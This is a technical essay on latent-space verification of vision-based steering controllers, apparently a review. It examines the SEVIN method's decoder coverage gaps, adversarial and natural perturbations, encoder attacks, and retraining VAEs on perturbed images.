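$$\min_{x\in D(C)}F(x)=\min_{z\in C}H(z).$$

This is true by definition. H applies F to exactly the images in the decoder range D(C), so both sides cover the same set of commands. The paper's proof relies on ReLU activations and on the claim that the decoder maps latent points to images one to one within each linear piece. The equation needs neither assumption. This matters because the paper's decoder ends in a sigmoid, a smooth curve with values between 0 and 1, and a decoder can map several latent points to the same image. α,β-CROWN can bound a sigmoid with straight lines, so its limits remain valid.

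Parameshwaran and Wang then replace D(C), the generated images, with X_A, the recorded images of that class. The theorem doesn't support this step, because eight latent variables can generate at most an eight-dimensional surface in a 5,120-dimensional space, and a camera image will almost never lie exactly on that surface.

An image with three pixels is enough to show the consequence. Let the decoder generate D(z) = (0.5 + z, 0.5 − z, 0.5) for z between 0.1 and 0.4. The third pixel represents a detail of the roadside that varies from frame to frame and that the VAE has learned only as an average. Let the controller be

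$$F(x)=x_2-x_1+4\,(x_3-0.5).$$

On generated images the last term is zero, so H(z) = −2z. The command stays between −0.8 and −0.2, and φ₁ holds. If the camera records (0.6, 0.4, 0.6), a clean image of the same bend with a slightly lighter roadside, the command is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 and the car steers right. The certificate is still correct, but it covers only generated images, and this image isn't one.

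*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* gives a formula for the earlier work that includes the encoder, so the network's input is D(E(x)), the reconstruction of an image x. Such a proof therefore covers how the controller responds to reconstructions.

To get from there to camera images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that reconstruction hardly changes the command. Their Assumption 1 is that |F(D(E(x))) − F(x)| never exceeds some limit ρ, and they aim for a ρ of about 1% of the command. With this assumption, an image x whose encoding lies in C satisfies

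$$\min_{z\in C}H(z)-\rho\ \le\ F(x)\ \le\ \max_{z\in C}H(z)+\rho .$$

If H reached at most −0.02 on the left-turn polytope and ρ were 0.004, every such image would get a command of −0.016 or less. This is the most direct way to turn a SEVIN result into a statement about camera images. But SEVIN reports only that the specifications hold, not the smallest and largest commands, so readers can't tell whether the specifications would still hold once ρ is allowed for. It also gives 1% as a target but no measured value. A relative target is hard to meet on a straight road, where the command is close to zero and 1% of it allows almost no error.

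Measuring ρ on recorded images would give a statistical estimate, not a proof. If 1,000 independent test frames all stayed within the limit, up to 0.3% of similar frames could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. At 30 frames per second, that rate would average one such frame every 11 seconds. The estimate would also apply only to frames like those in the test.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) treats mapping from the latent space back to the original one as a separate step. Its encoder has special properties that let convex optimization find the original states corresponding to a latent point. One of its examples compresses six dimensions to two, whereas even a small driving image has 5,120 pixels. For SEVIN, proving Assumption 1 would require bounding the difference between F(D(E(x))) and F(x) over a stated set of camera images, with every pixel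 as an input. Parameshwaran and Wang introduced latent variables to avoid this high-dimensional problem.

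## Why a model of clean images misses perturbed ones

The limit ρ that connects Parameshwaran and Wang's generated images to camera images is an estimate from recorded frames, and it holds only for frames like them. Blurred, darkened or attacked frames are different. The argument that a certificate built on clean data doesn't cover such a frame, x′, has four steps:

1. The verifier proves that F(D(z)) lies in A for every z in C. The proof covers the decoder range D(C) and no other image.
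2. Training on clean data rewards a decoder for reproducing clean images. It never penalizes a decoder that can't produce a blurred one.
3. On the road, the controller receives x′ itself and not the reconstruction D(E(x′)), because the VAE is not part of the vehicle.
4. Unless some z in C generates x′, the certificate puts no limit on the command F(x′).

The controller may still steer correctly on x′, but the certificate is not evidence that it does. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* runs DAVE-2 on perturbed and unperturbed frames and reports the largest difference in steering. This directly measures the change in steering, which the certificate does not cover, but only for the frames tested.

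*Coverage* is the degree to which a perturbation set or decoder range contains the images that the camera can deliver. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, measure it for a single perturbed image by the distance to the nearest generated one:

$$\min_{z\in C}\ \|D(z)-x'\|.$$

The coverage measure was developed for models trained on perturbed images, but it works just as well for a decoder trained on clean ones. A formula defines exactly which images a pixel ball contains. A learned set has no such formula, so an engineer has to measure its coverage on examples.

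### Three ways to lose a perturbation

A perturbed image can lie outside the decoder range, the encoder can give it a misleading latent value, or the decoder can turn it back into a clean image and so hide the perturbation. The earlier three-pixel example can show all of these if the third pixel is 0.5 in every clean image and z can also be negative, which gives right-hand bends. As before,

$$D(z)=(0.5+z,\ 0.5-z,\ 0.5),\qquad F(x)=x_2-x_1+4\,(x_3-0.5).$$

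For z = 0.2, the clean image is (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) and the command is −0.4, a left turn. A perturbation raises the third pixel to 0.6, giving x′ = (0.7, 0.3, 0.6). The command for x′ is 0, so the car drives straight in a left-hand bend. No z generates x′, because the decoder's third pixel is always 0.5.

Whether anyone notices depends on the encoder. Compare these two:

$$E_1(x)=\tfrac12(x_1-x_2),\qquad E_2(x)=\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)-3\,(x_3-0.5).$$

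| | With E₁ | With E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent value of x′ | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Reconstruction | (0.7, 0.3, 0.5), the clean left-hand bend | (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), a right-hand bend |
| Command for the reconstruction | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Command for x′ itself | 0 | 0 |

With E₁, the reconstruction is the clean image and the controller's command for it is correct, so the analysis no longer includes the perturbation. With E₂, an engineer who uses the latent value to look up the appropriate certificate would choose the one for right turns. Both encoders reproduce every clean image exactly, so clean data cannot show which is better.

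The same is true of the controller. The factor 4 in F could be 0 or 40 without changing any command on clean images, so training on clean images doesn't limit how strongly a controller reacts to a change that those images never contain.

*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* warns that if a decoder doesn't reproduce the variations of some attribute, verification may wrongly suggest that the network is invariant to that attribute. For example, if a decoder turned every foggy frame into a clear one, verification would give the same result for a controller that is unaffected by fog and one that fails in it.

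### How much of a small perturbation the decoder can reproduce

Suppose each of the 5,120 pixels in a small driving image changes by 2/255. The Euclidean length of the change is

$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{5120}\approx 0.56.$$

Suppose also that the clean image lies in the decoder range, and that the range is locally a flat surface with eight dimensions, one per latent variable. On average, the squared length of a random perturbation is spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions, so only 8/5,120 of it, or 0.16%, lies along the surface. The perturbed image is therefore still about 0.56 away from the nearest image the decoder can generate.

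If F changes by at most K per unit of distance, the command for the perturbed image can differ from a certified command by up to 0.56·K. Keeping this difference within 0.012, the tolerance that Ghalan and colleagues derived for a lasting steering error, requires K to be at most about 0.021. For the linear controller described earlier, with weights of 0.001 and −0.001, K is 0.072, more than three times that limit. The worst perturbation of size 2/255 moves its command by 0.040, while a random pattern of the same size typically moves it by 0.0006, so tests with random noise would not reveal the problem.

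The assumption that the clean image lies exactly in the decoder range is optimistic. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.0041 for an ordinary VAE with 64 latent variables on clean CIFAR-10 images. With the same error per pixel, a driving image would be 4.58 away from its reconstruction before any perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.56 at right angles to that error would increase the distance only to 4.62, so reconstruction error would be a poor warning signal for such perturbations on the road. At that distance, K would also have to be below 0.0026, which makes a distance-based guarantee even harder to obtain.

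Counting dimensions works for random patterns but not for changes in weather or light. Brightening every pixel by 0.2 is a change of length 14.3, about 25 times as long as the change above. The decoder may still reproduce most of this brightening if the clean recordings include both bright and dull days.

### Adversarial images on and off the data manifold

Researchers often picture natural images as a thin, curved surface, called the *data manifold*, in the space of all possible images. An on-manifold perturbation moves an image along this surface to another natural-looking image, while an off-manifold perturbation moves it away from the surface. A decoder trained on clean data can at best approximate the manifold of clean images.

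Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether ordinary attacks produce images on or off the manifold. They built a dataset by using a program to shift, shear, scale and rotate letters from 1,000 typefaces, so they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked letter classifiers with pixel changes of up to 0.3 and collected 4,377 adversarial images. For each one, they searched for the nearest image on the manifold, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A cruder test on 3,837 adversarial images of handwritten characters gave the same result.

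A random direction would also be nearly at a right angle to the manifold, with less than 1% of its squared length along it, because the program has six adjustable numbers and the images have 784 pixels. The experiment therefore shows that attacks succeed without following the manifold, but not that they avoid it.

Stutz and colleagues also searched for on-manifold adversarial images by slightly changing an image's latent value, decoding it, and checking whether the classifier got the result wrong. Such images exist, but they were much harder to find than off-manifold ones, and the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. More training data reduced the success of these attacks along with the ordinary test error. It hardly affected off-manifold attacks unless the training included adversarial images.

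This is directly relevant to latent verification, because Stutz and colleagues attacked the same combination of decoder and network, F(D(z)), that SEVIN verifies. A SEVIN certificate rules out on-manifold errors within its region, but more clean data would tend to reduce those errors anyway. The certificate doesn't cover off-manifold errors, which more clean data does little to reduce.

More recent results are consistent with this, though mostly for classifiers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates how many dimensions the natural images of one class occupy, and how many are occupied by all the images that a network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, natural classes had about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method. The network's set had about 3,060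 by one method and at least 500 by the other. Some of the variety in the samples from the network's set comes from the random noise used to start them. But across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets withstood attacks better, so the measure reflects more than the starting noise.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial images become easier to construct as the number of input values grows, but leaves open whether geometry or network architecture is the cause. SEVIN reduces 5,120 inputs to eight, and may therefore make verification easier partly by removing the directions in which attacks are easiest. *GeoDetect* (2026) similarly found that attacks on a model linking images and text moved the images' internal representations in directions that clean images rarely use.

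There is less direct evidence for driving. In Bouzidi and colleagues' attacks, the perturbed front-camera images look almost identical to the clean ones, yet the planner switches to a different group of candidate trajectories, such as fast ones that don't account for the car ahead. A decoder with eight latent variables could hardly reproduce such a faint pattern, and would probably output the ordinary road scene without it.

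### Perturbations that the clean model does contain

The coverage argument doesn't apply to perturbed images that lie in or near the clean decoder range. These include images with lighting changes that occur in the recordings. They may also include slightly blurred images, because decoders often produce images that are less sharp than the originals. If the decoder's output for a frame is a blurred copy of it, a camera image with the same amount of blur is closer to the decoder range than the sharp original is.

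Attackers can also search the decoder range. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how to attack driving systems by altering latent values and decoding them into an image with a VAE. A penalty keeps the latent values close to those of natural images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a similar attack on image classifiers, using the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

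A SEVIN certificate would rule out any command outside A if the attacker used the verifier's decoder and stayed within C. But attackers choose their own decoders, and one like Stable Diffusion's can generate images of almost anything. An image in its range may lie far outside the range of the verifier's decoder, which has learned to represent one simulated track with eight variables.

### Attacks on the encoder

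Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, showed that misleading latent values are easy to produce. Their most effective attack takes the latent value of a target image and searches for a small change to another image that makes the encoder output nearly the same value. They tested it on a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained together with a network that is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. With photographs of house numbers, the decoder reconstructed about 85 of 100 attacked images as convincing zeros. On handwritten digits, random noise of the same size as the attack did not significantly change the reconstructions.

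The changes to the house numbers were fairly large, at about 13 of the 255 intensity steps per color value. Two of the twelve attacked images shown in the paper look like zeros even before encoding. Xu and colleagues tested smaller changes, of at most 2 steps, on CIFAR-10. An attack on the encoder raised an ordinary VAE's mean squared error from 0.0041 to 0.0216. The mean squared change in the input was at most 0.00006, so the error rose by more than 280 times that amount.

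CIVET trains the VAE to limit this error. For each training image, it bounds the means and standard deviations that the encoder can output over the surrounding pixel ball. It then finds a box of latent values that contains at least a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%, for every distribution within those bounds. Training reduces an upper bound on the decoder's error over that box. At 2/255, the error under the same attack was 0.0053 and the proved limit was 0.0055. The error on clean images was 0.0049, slightly higher than the ordinary VAE's. At 8/255, training took 296 minutes instead of 45.

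A more robust VAE helps with verifying a controller because it no longer gives an attacked left-hand bend the latent value of a right-hand bend. But it also reconstructs the attacked frame almost identically to the clean one, so the reconstruction leaves out the perturbation that the controller still receives. This problem gets worse as the VAE becomes more resistant to the attack.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

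A generative model also assigns each image a probability density, usually called its likelihood, but using low likelihood to recognize uncovered frames can fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, on images of house numbers. The model needed 3.464 bits per color value to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. VAEs showed the same pattern. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

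An image can have high density without being typical. Suppose each of 5,120 pixels followed an independent Gaussian distribution centered on medium gray. The image with the highest density would be uniformly gray, but almost every image drawn from this distribution would look like static. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes checking whether the likelihoods of new images match those of familiar data, which flags unusually high values as well as low ones. This test detected several, but not all, of the unfamiliar datasets that a test for low likelihoods alone had missed.

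*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) finds that simple images tend to get higher likelihoods than complex ones, and corrects for this in its test. Fog, darkness and blur remove detail. A model trained on clear roads might therefore give a foggy frame a higher likelihood than a clear one, and a test that rejects only low likelihoods would accept the foggy one. This is inferred from other kinds of images and was not measured on road scenes.

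### Enlarging the latent region

The small margin that Parameshwaran and Wang add around their polytopes covers noise in the latent values but not in the pixels. In the three-pixel example, extending the range of z leaves the third pixel at 0.5, so there is still no value of z that generates (0.7, 0.3, 0.6). Enlarging C too far also adds generated images that require a different command.

Adding a pattern δ to the decoder's output does reach new images, and the verifier then has to bound F(D(z) + δ). If the pattern is known and fixed, the problem still has only eight free inputs. This case matters because attackers can look for a single pattern that works on almost any frame. *UniAda* (2026) describes such an attack on three networks that output steering and acceleration. The same pattern in every frame could cause a lasting steering error. But if δ can be any pattern up to a given size,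 the problem has as many free inputs as a pixel ball.

*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* attaches an invertible encoder to the output of the network's early layers and verifies the remaining layers over a region of the encoder's latent space. This covers any camera image, perturbed or not, whose latent value falls in the region. The method uses no decoded images, so a reconstruction can't hide the perturbation. The paper tests the method on classifiers and acknowledges that the region may not contain every variation it should. An adversarial perturbation could still push an image out of the region, but running the early layers and the encoder on the image would show this.

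### Projecting camera images before steering

The vehicle could also run the VAE on every frame and steer by F(D(E(x))), so that the controller would receive only decoder images. If the vehicle also kept the latent value inside C, a certificate for C would apply to every frame, however perturbed. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes reducing an image's dimensions as a useful way to isolate and possibly remove adversarial noise.

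But the projected controller is a different controller, and engineers would have to test its driving from the beginning. If the VAE has never learned to reproduce a pedestrian, it may remove the pedestrian from the image before the image reaches F. A certificate for the projected controller also doesn't guarantee correct steering. In the three-pixel example, projection with E₁ restores the correct command of −0.4, but projection with E₂ makes the car steer right in a left-hand bend. This violates no certificate, because the command is correct for the image that the decoder produced.

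Projection has a poor record against attackers who know about it. The best-known example is Defense-GAN, which searches a generative model's latent space for the image closest to the input and classifies that image. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked several published defenses, including Defense-GAN, with methods adapted to each. According to Stutz and colleagues, only adversarial training was effective in that evaluation. They also describe some of the evaluation's adversarial images as similar to their own on-manifold ones, which projection can't remove because they already lie on the manifold. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also warns against trusting generative models as a defense, since attackers can fool these models too.

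These results are for image classifiers, and a steering controller might do better or worse. A fair test would have to let the attacker optimize the camera image through E, D and F together.

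## Retraining the latent model on perturbed images

A decoder trained only on clean images can't generate most perturbed ones, so the obvious remedy is to train it on perturbed images too. Parameshwaran and Wang do this for brightness changes and motion blur in the second half of their work on SEVIN.

### How SEVIN adds perturbed images

The procedure has six steps:

1. Perturb every clean image at a random strength within a chosen range.
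2. Give the perturbed image the steering label of the clean one.
3. Combine the clean and perturbed images into one dataset, twice as large as the original.
4. Train a new VAE on this dataset. It has to reproduce a blurred image as a blurred image, without sharpening it.
5. Encode the images, group them by steering label, and build a new polytope for each group.
6. Attach the new decoder to the controller and verify the same five specifications as before.

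Parameshwaran and Wang train a separate VAE for each perturbation and level:

| Level | Brightness, relative to the original | Vertical blur kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–120% | 1 or 2 pixels |
| 2 | 60–140% | 3 or 4 pixels |
| 3 | 50–150% | 5 or 6 pixels |

The three-pixel example shows why this can work. Suppose training includes images whose third pixel rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the VAE learns a second latent variable for that change:

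$$D(z)=(0.5+z_1,\ 0.5-z_1,\ 0.5+z_2),\qquad H(z)=-2z_1+4z_2 .$$

For left-hand bends with z₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and z₂ between 0 and 0.1, the largest command is now 0.2, a right turn, so the verifier detects the failure it missed with the clean model.

The second step, keeping the clean image's label, ensures that the controller's errors are still counted. If a darkened left-hand bend makes the controller steer right, the image stays with the left turns and counts as an error. The formula that groups images by the controller's own output would move it to the right turns, and the error would disappear. Keeping the label works only for perturbations that leave the correct command unchanged. Parameshwaran and Wang also mention rotations and translations as possible perturbations but report no results for them. A shifted view may need a different command, so the old label could be wrong.

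The levels are milder than they sound. A one-pixel kernel doesn't blur the image, so if both sizes are equally common at level 1, only a quarter of the combined dataset is blurred. If the brightness percentage multiplies every pixel, asphalt with a value of 0.5 falls to 0.25 at the darkest setting, compared with 0.1 in the night image described earlier. The brightness ranges are nested, but the blur levels don't overlap, so a VAE trained on clean images and images blurred with kernels of 5 or 6 pixels gets no training images blurred with a kernel of 3.

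### Clean and blurred images in latent space

Parameshwaran and Wang use t-SNE to plot the encodings of clean and motion-blurred images in two dimensions. They find that the two kinds of image form separate groups, and conclude that the VAE has learned the blur as an additional feature and can distinguish clean from perturbed images "quite precisely".

The plot is weak evidence for that. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that one cannot infer from such a plot how separated the clusters are or, in some cases, whether there are clusters at all. A simple classifier trained on the original eight latent variables would be a better test. If it could tell new blurred frames from new clean ones, the latent variables would contain information about blur. To show that the decoder can generate blur, one would also have to measure how closely it reproduces blurred frames it wasn't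 trained on.

If the two groups are far apart, the polytopes could exclude the most strongly blurred frames. SEVIN keeps only latent points within two standard deviations of a steering group's mean. With one cluster of clean frames and another of blurred ones, that mean lies between the clusters, and the points farthest from it are excluded first.

### Results on perturbed images

The table gives the verification time in seconds for each specification shown to hold, and a dash marks those not shown to hold. Specification φ₁ forbids steering right in left turns, and φ₂ forbids steering left in right turns. For their corresponding groups, φ₃ requires commands from −0.4 to −0.1, φ₄ from −0.1 to 0.1, and φ₅ from 0.1 to 0.4.

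| Network | Perturbation | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | φ₄ | φ₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet | brightness 80–120% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.33 | – |
| NvidiaNet | brightness 60–140% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.39 | – |
| ResNet18 | brightness 80–120% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| ResNet18 | brightness 60–140% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | brightness 50–150% | 0.71 | – | 0.61 | 0.59 | – |
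| NvidiaNet | blur 1–2 pixels | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| NvidiaNet | blur 3–4 pixels | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 | – |
| ResNet18 | blur 1–2 pixels | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| ResNet18 | blur 3–4 pixels | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| ResNet18 | blur 5–6 pixels | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.82 |

Forty-five of the 50 cases hold, and all five failures concern right turns. On clean images, φ₅ already took longer to verify than any other specification for both networks, which may mean it held by a small margin. Parameshwaran and Wang don't discuss why right turns are harder. They may be harder because the track has fewer of them.

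The paper's text contradicts these results in three places. It says NvidiaNet fails φ₅ at both levels of both perturbations, but the results show φ₅ holding at the mildest blur. It says ResNet18 begins to fail at the third level of both perturbations, but the results show failures only for brightness. It also says every verification took less than a second, but one took 1.82 seconds. If the tabulated results are correct, blur did less harm than the text suggests.

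Parameshwaran and Wang conclude that ResNet18 is more robust than NvidiaNet. The 20 cases common to both networks support this, since NvidiaNet fails three and ResNet18 fails none. Parameshwaran and Wang report no third-level results for NvidiaNet.

"Robust" here means satisfying specifications that restrict the command for a whole group of images. These specifications don't limit how far a perturbation can move the command for a single frame. For example, φ₅ would still hold if darkening a frame changed the command from 0.4 to 0.1.

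### Whether the controller caused a failure

ResNet18 satisfies φ₂ with brightness between 60% and 140%, but not between 50% and 150%. The VAE, the polytopes and the sampled latent points all changed along with the range, and any of them could have changed the verdict, so the two results don't establish that the controller tolerates only the narrower range.

For example, the polytopes for left and right turns may overlap at the third level, in which case almost any controller fails φ₁ or φ₂. The same could happen between φ₄ and φ₅. In the results, φ₄ holds wherever φ₅ fails, which is consistent with such an overlap.

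ResNet18 satisfies both φ₄ and φ₅ at the levels where NvidiaNet has its three failures. If both networks were evaluated with the same decoder and polytopes, overlap can't explain the difference, and NvidiaNet itself is the likely cause. This assumes that the groups come from recorded steering commands. If they come from each controller's own output, the two networks had different polytopes and the comparison is much weaker. There is no such comparison for ResNet18's failures at the third level.

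Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show how often the verdict changes for reasons unrelated to the controller. It would be better still to train one VAE on all three brightness levels and verify the controller over a small region of its latent space and a larger one around it. Any failure in the larger region would then come from the added images, because both checks would use the same decoder.

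The failures are reported without a time or a counterexample, so readers can't tell whether the verifier refuted the property or gave up. A counterexample would be especially informative here because it is only eight numbers, which anyone could decode into an image and look at. A plausible dark road bending right would mean the controller has a real problem, while two faint roads on top of each other would mean the problem is in the latent model.

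Such images are a real possibility because the convex hull of a steering group contains every point on the line between a clean frame and a blurred one. If the clean frame shows a gentle bend and the blurred frame a tight one, the decoder might generate a moderately blurred, medium bend from the midpoint, which would be sensible to include. But it might also generate a mixture of both roads that is neither a clean image nor a blurred one.

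These additional images can loosen the bounds and prevent a true property from being proved, but they can't make a false one provable. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* measured a similar effect in a simulated braking system, where a generator's latent variables added variation that the camera didn't produce. The computed set of reachable states was 2 to 637 times as large with that generator as with one that had no such variables. Separate polytopes for clean and blurred frames would remove many of the mixtures, but might also remove the intermediate strengths of blur that an engineer wants to cover.

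### The speed comparison

Parameshwaran and Wang also used the same tool to verify φ₁ and φ₂ for brightness changes directly on pixels. This took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in the latent space at the first two levels. SEVIN was 7 to 11 times as fast, with 1/640 as many inputs. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in inputs because the verifier still has to pass its bounds through every layer of the controller, and in the latent space it has to pass them through the decoder as well.

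They state that all specifications hold with both methods, but ResNet18 failed φ₂ in the latent space at the strongest brightness level. They don't say which brightness level they used for the pixel test.

It's also unclear what the pixel test proved. They set a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and computed bounds "for all images" in a class. This could mean that one box spans all left-turn images and another spans all right-turn images. But those two boxes would almost certainly overlap, because nearly straight roads look much the same whether the steering is slightly left or slightly right. The two specifications could then hardly both hold, so the reported success makes this reading unlikely.

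More likely, each image had its own box. If the box covered 80–120% of the original brightness, an asphalt pixel of 0.5 could take any value from 0.4 to 0.6 independently of its neighbors, a change of up to about 25 steps out of 255. Neurify refuted a looser steering limit on all ten test images when pixels could change by only 8 steps. The networks and properties differ, but a proof at 25 steps would be surprising, so the boxes were probably much narrower.

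The times are hard to interpret without these details. If 3.2 seconds is the time for one image, checking 1,000 images would take almost an hour, and SEVIN's advantage would be far greater than tenfold. If it is the time for all images in the class, the advantage is as reported. Even then, the two methods verify different sets of images. The pixel proof covers any camera image inside its boxes, while SEVIN covers a continuous range of road views, but only as its decoder generates them. SEVIN's times also exclude training the VAEs, although engineers can reuse a trained VAE for several controllers and specifications.

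### What random perturbations leave out

SEVIN draws its perturbation strengths at random rather than searching for the most harmful ones. This hardly matters for brightness because it is a single number, so a few thousand frames sample its range densely, and the verifier then searches the decoder's range for the worst case.

When every pixel can change separately, random sampling will not find the patterns that strongly affect a controller. Random patterns barely change the command of the linear controller described earlier. Only about one in a trillion would have even a tenth of the worst pattern's effect, so no training set would contain one by chance.

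Retraining on images chosen to harm control can also help in natural conditions. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, used a simulated aircraft that follows a runway's center line by camera. They searched a VAE's latent space for images that made the aircraft follow the line badly, penalizing distance from the original latent value, and retrained the vision network on those images. At night, the control cost, which combines tracking errors and control effort, was 36% lower than after training with random contrast, brightness and blur.

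The comparison favors the search because the VAE had learned from night images, while the random changes contained no information from such images. Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge that they had to train the VAE on night images before it could render them. A search through a latent space can find only what the decoder can already generate. They also kept the decoder fixed, so their method makes the vision network more robust but doesn't extend the range of images the decoder can generate.

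### Adversarially trained autoencoders

Adversarial training replaces random perturbations with ones that an attack has optimized against the network during training. For an autoencoder, its effect depends on the image that the decoder has to output. If x is a clean image and x′ its perturbed version, training can minimize either of two errors:

$$\|D(E(x'))-x'\|^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad\|D(E(x'))-x\|^2 .$$

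SEVIN minimizes the first, which trains the decoder to generate the perturbation. Minimizing the second trains the VAE to remove the perturbation, which can make a system more robust but doesn't bring perturbed images into the decoder's range.

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the second error. The researchers attacked the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion with changes of up to 8/255 per color value and trained its encoder to restore the clean image. Reconstructions of clean images also improved on most measures. But they froze the decoder, so it still generates the same image from each latent value. A verifier that used this decoder over an unchanged latent region would get the same result before and after the training.

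*AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel et al., 2022) applies the idea to steering. It attaches a decoder to the early layers of a steering network, trains the whole network to predict the steering angle and restore the clean image at the same time, and removes the decoder before testing. The paper calls its training adversarial, but the perturbations are random, and their maximum strength rises during training. On one set of real driving images, the mean steering error under a single perturbation was 3.5, compared with 11.3 for a network trained only on clean images. AutoJoin's network had trained only on single perturbations, and its error roughly tripled to 11.2 when they were combined, compared with 25.0 for the network trained on clean images. SEVIN's certificates have a similar gap, because none of its VAEs learned from images that were both dark and blurred.

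Training can also compare latent values instead of images. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, study models that encode a camera image and predict how the scene will respond to a robot's actions. Their attack makes the encoder return the latent value of a different scene. As a defense, they train the encoder to give a worst-case perturbed image the same latent value that the original encoder gave the clean one. In three simulated control tasks, the attack made the model prefer the wrong sequence of actions in 63–90% of cases before this training and 7–15% after it. Training on images from the task was important, and the protection was incomplete for the most complex scenes. They also prove that if an encoder gives two scenes the same latent value, but the scenes respond differently to the same action, no later component can correct the error.

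That defense would help a controller that steers from latent variables, but SEVIN's controller steers from the camera image and does not use the encoder.

A model that resists attacks can still be hard to verify. Xu and colleagues compared an adversarially trained VAE with one trained by CIVET, their method of minimizing a proved limit on the error. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained VAE had a mean squared error of 0.0093 under the attack that maximizes reconstruction error, lower than CIVET's 0.0124. But its proved limit was 0.0760, compared with 0.0153 for CIVET. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) reports a much larger gap for networks that turn camera images into robot actions. The proved output range was hundreds of units wide after adversarial training and a few units wide after training on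 whole sets of inputs, although both networks did about equally well on sampled inputs.

No published work appears to train a latent model on adversarial images to verify a driving controller. Recent latent models for verification serve other purposes. Akinwande and colleagues, for instance, want theirs to capture the variation the sensor produces, which need not include patterns optimized against a particular controller.

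Simply adding adversarial images to SEVIN's training set would probably achieve little, because a VAE learns to reproduce whatever reduces its pixel error most. Changing every pixel by 2/255 produces a mean squared difference of 0.00006, about 1.5% of the error that Xu and colleagues measured for an ordinary VAE on clean CIFAR-10 images. Failing to reproduce the adversarial pattern would therefore barely increase the VAE's error. By contrast, if asphalt darkens from 0.5 to 0.4 and the VAE doesn't reproduce the change, the squared error in each asphalt pixel is 0.01, more than twice the ordinary VAE's average, so training strongly favors learning the change.

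One possible solution is to penalize the VAE whenever the controller reacts differently to the reconstruction than to the perturbed image, by adding a term such as

$$\lambda\,\big|F(D(E(x')))-F(x')\big|^2 ,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The decoder would then have to preserve whatever affects the steering, however faint. But it could satisfy this term by drawing a different pattern with the same effect, so the generated image might still not resemble the attacked one. The VAE would also depend on one controller and on the attack used in training. A new controller would need new adversarial images, and a certificate could still miss patterns that a stronger attack would find.

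## Latent variables that represent the perturbation

SEVIN's retrained VAE uses the same eight latent variables to represent the road and the image perturbation. None of them represents blur strength, so an engineer can't specify a particular bend at every blur strength up to a given limit by choosing a range of latent values. Other methods give the perturbation its own variables, so that a range of values for those variables corresponds to a range of perturbations.

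### Learning a perturbation set from image pairs

Wong and Kolter learn a perturbation set from pairs of images, each consisting of a clean image x and a perturbed version x′. They use a *conditional VAE* with three networks. The encoder takes both images and outputs a distribution over latent values. A second network takes only the clean image and predicts the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of that distribution. The decoder generates a perturbed image from a latent value and the clean image. The training loss penalizes the decoder's error in reproducing x′ and the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the predicted one.

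Since the decoder receives the clean image, the latent variables only have to describe what changed. According to Wong and Kolter, this avoids the blurriness typical of VAEs. After training, they discard the encoder and define the perturbation set of x as

$$S(x)=\{D(z,x):\ z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot u,\ \ \|u\|\le R\},$$

where R is the radius of a ball in the latent space.

They want such a set to have two properties. The *necessary subset* property holds if the set contains an image within a stated error of the observed perturbed image, and this error bounds the coverage distance defined earlier. The *sufficient likelihood* property holds if a random draw from the set produces the observed image with at least a stated probability. A proof depends only on coverage, because a verifier treats all images in the set alike. The probability matters when engineers draw random images from the set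 to train a network.

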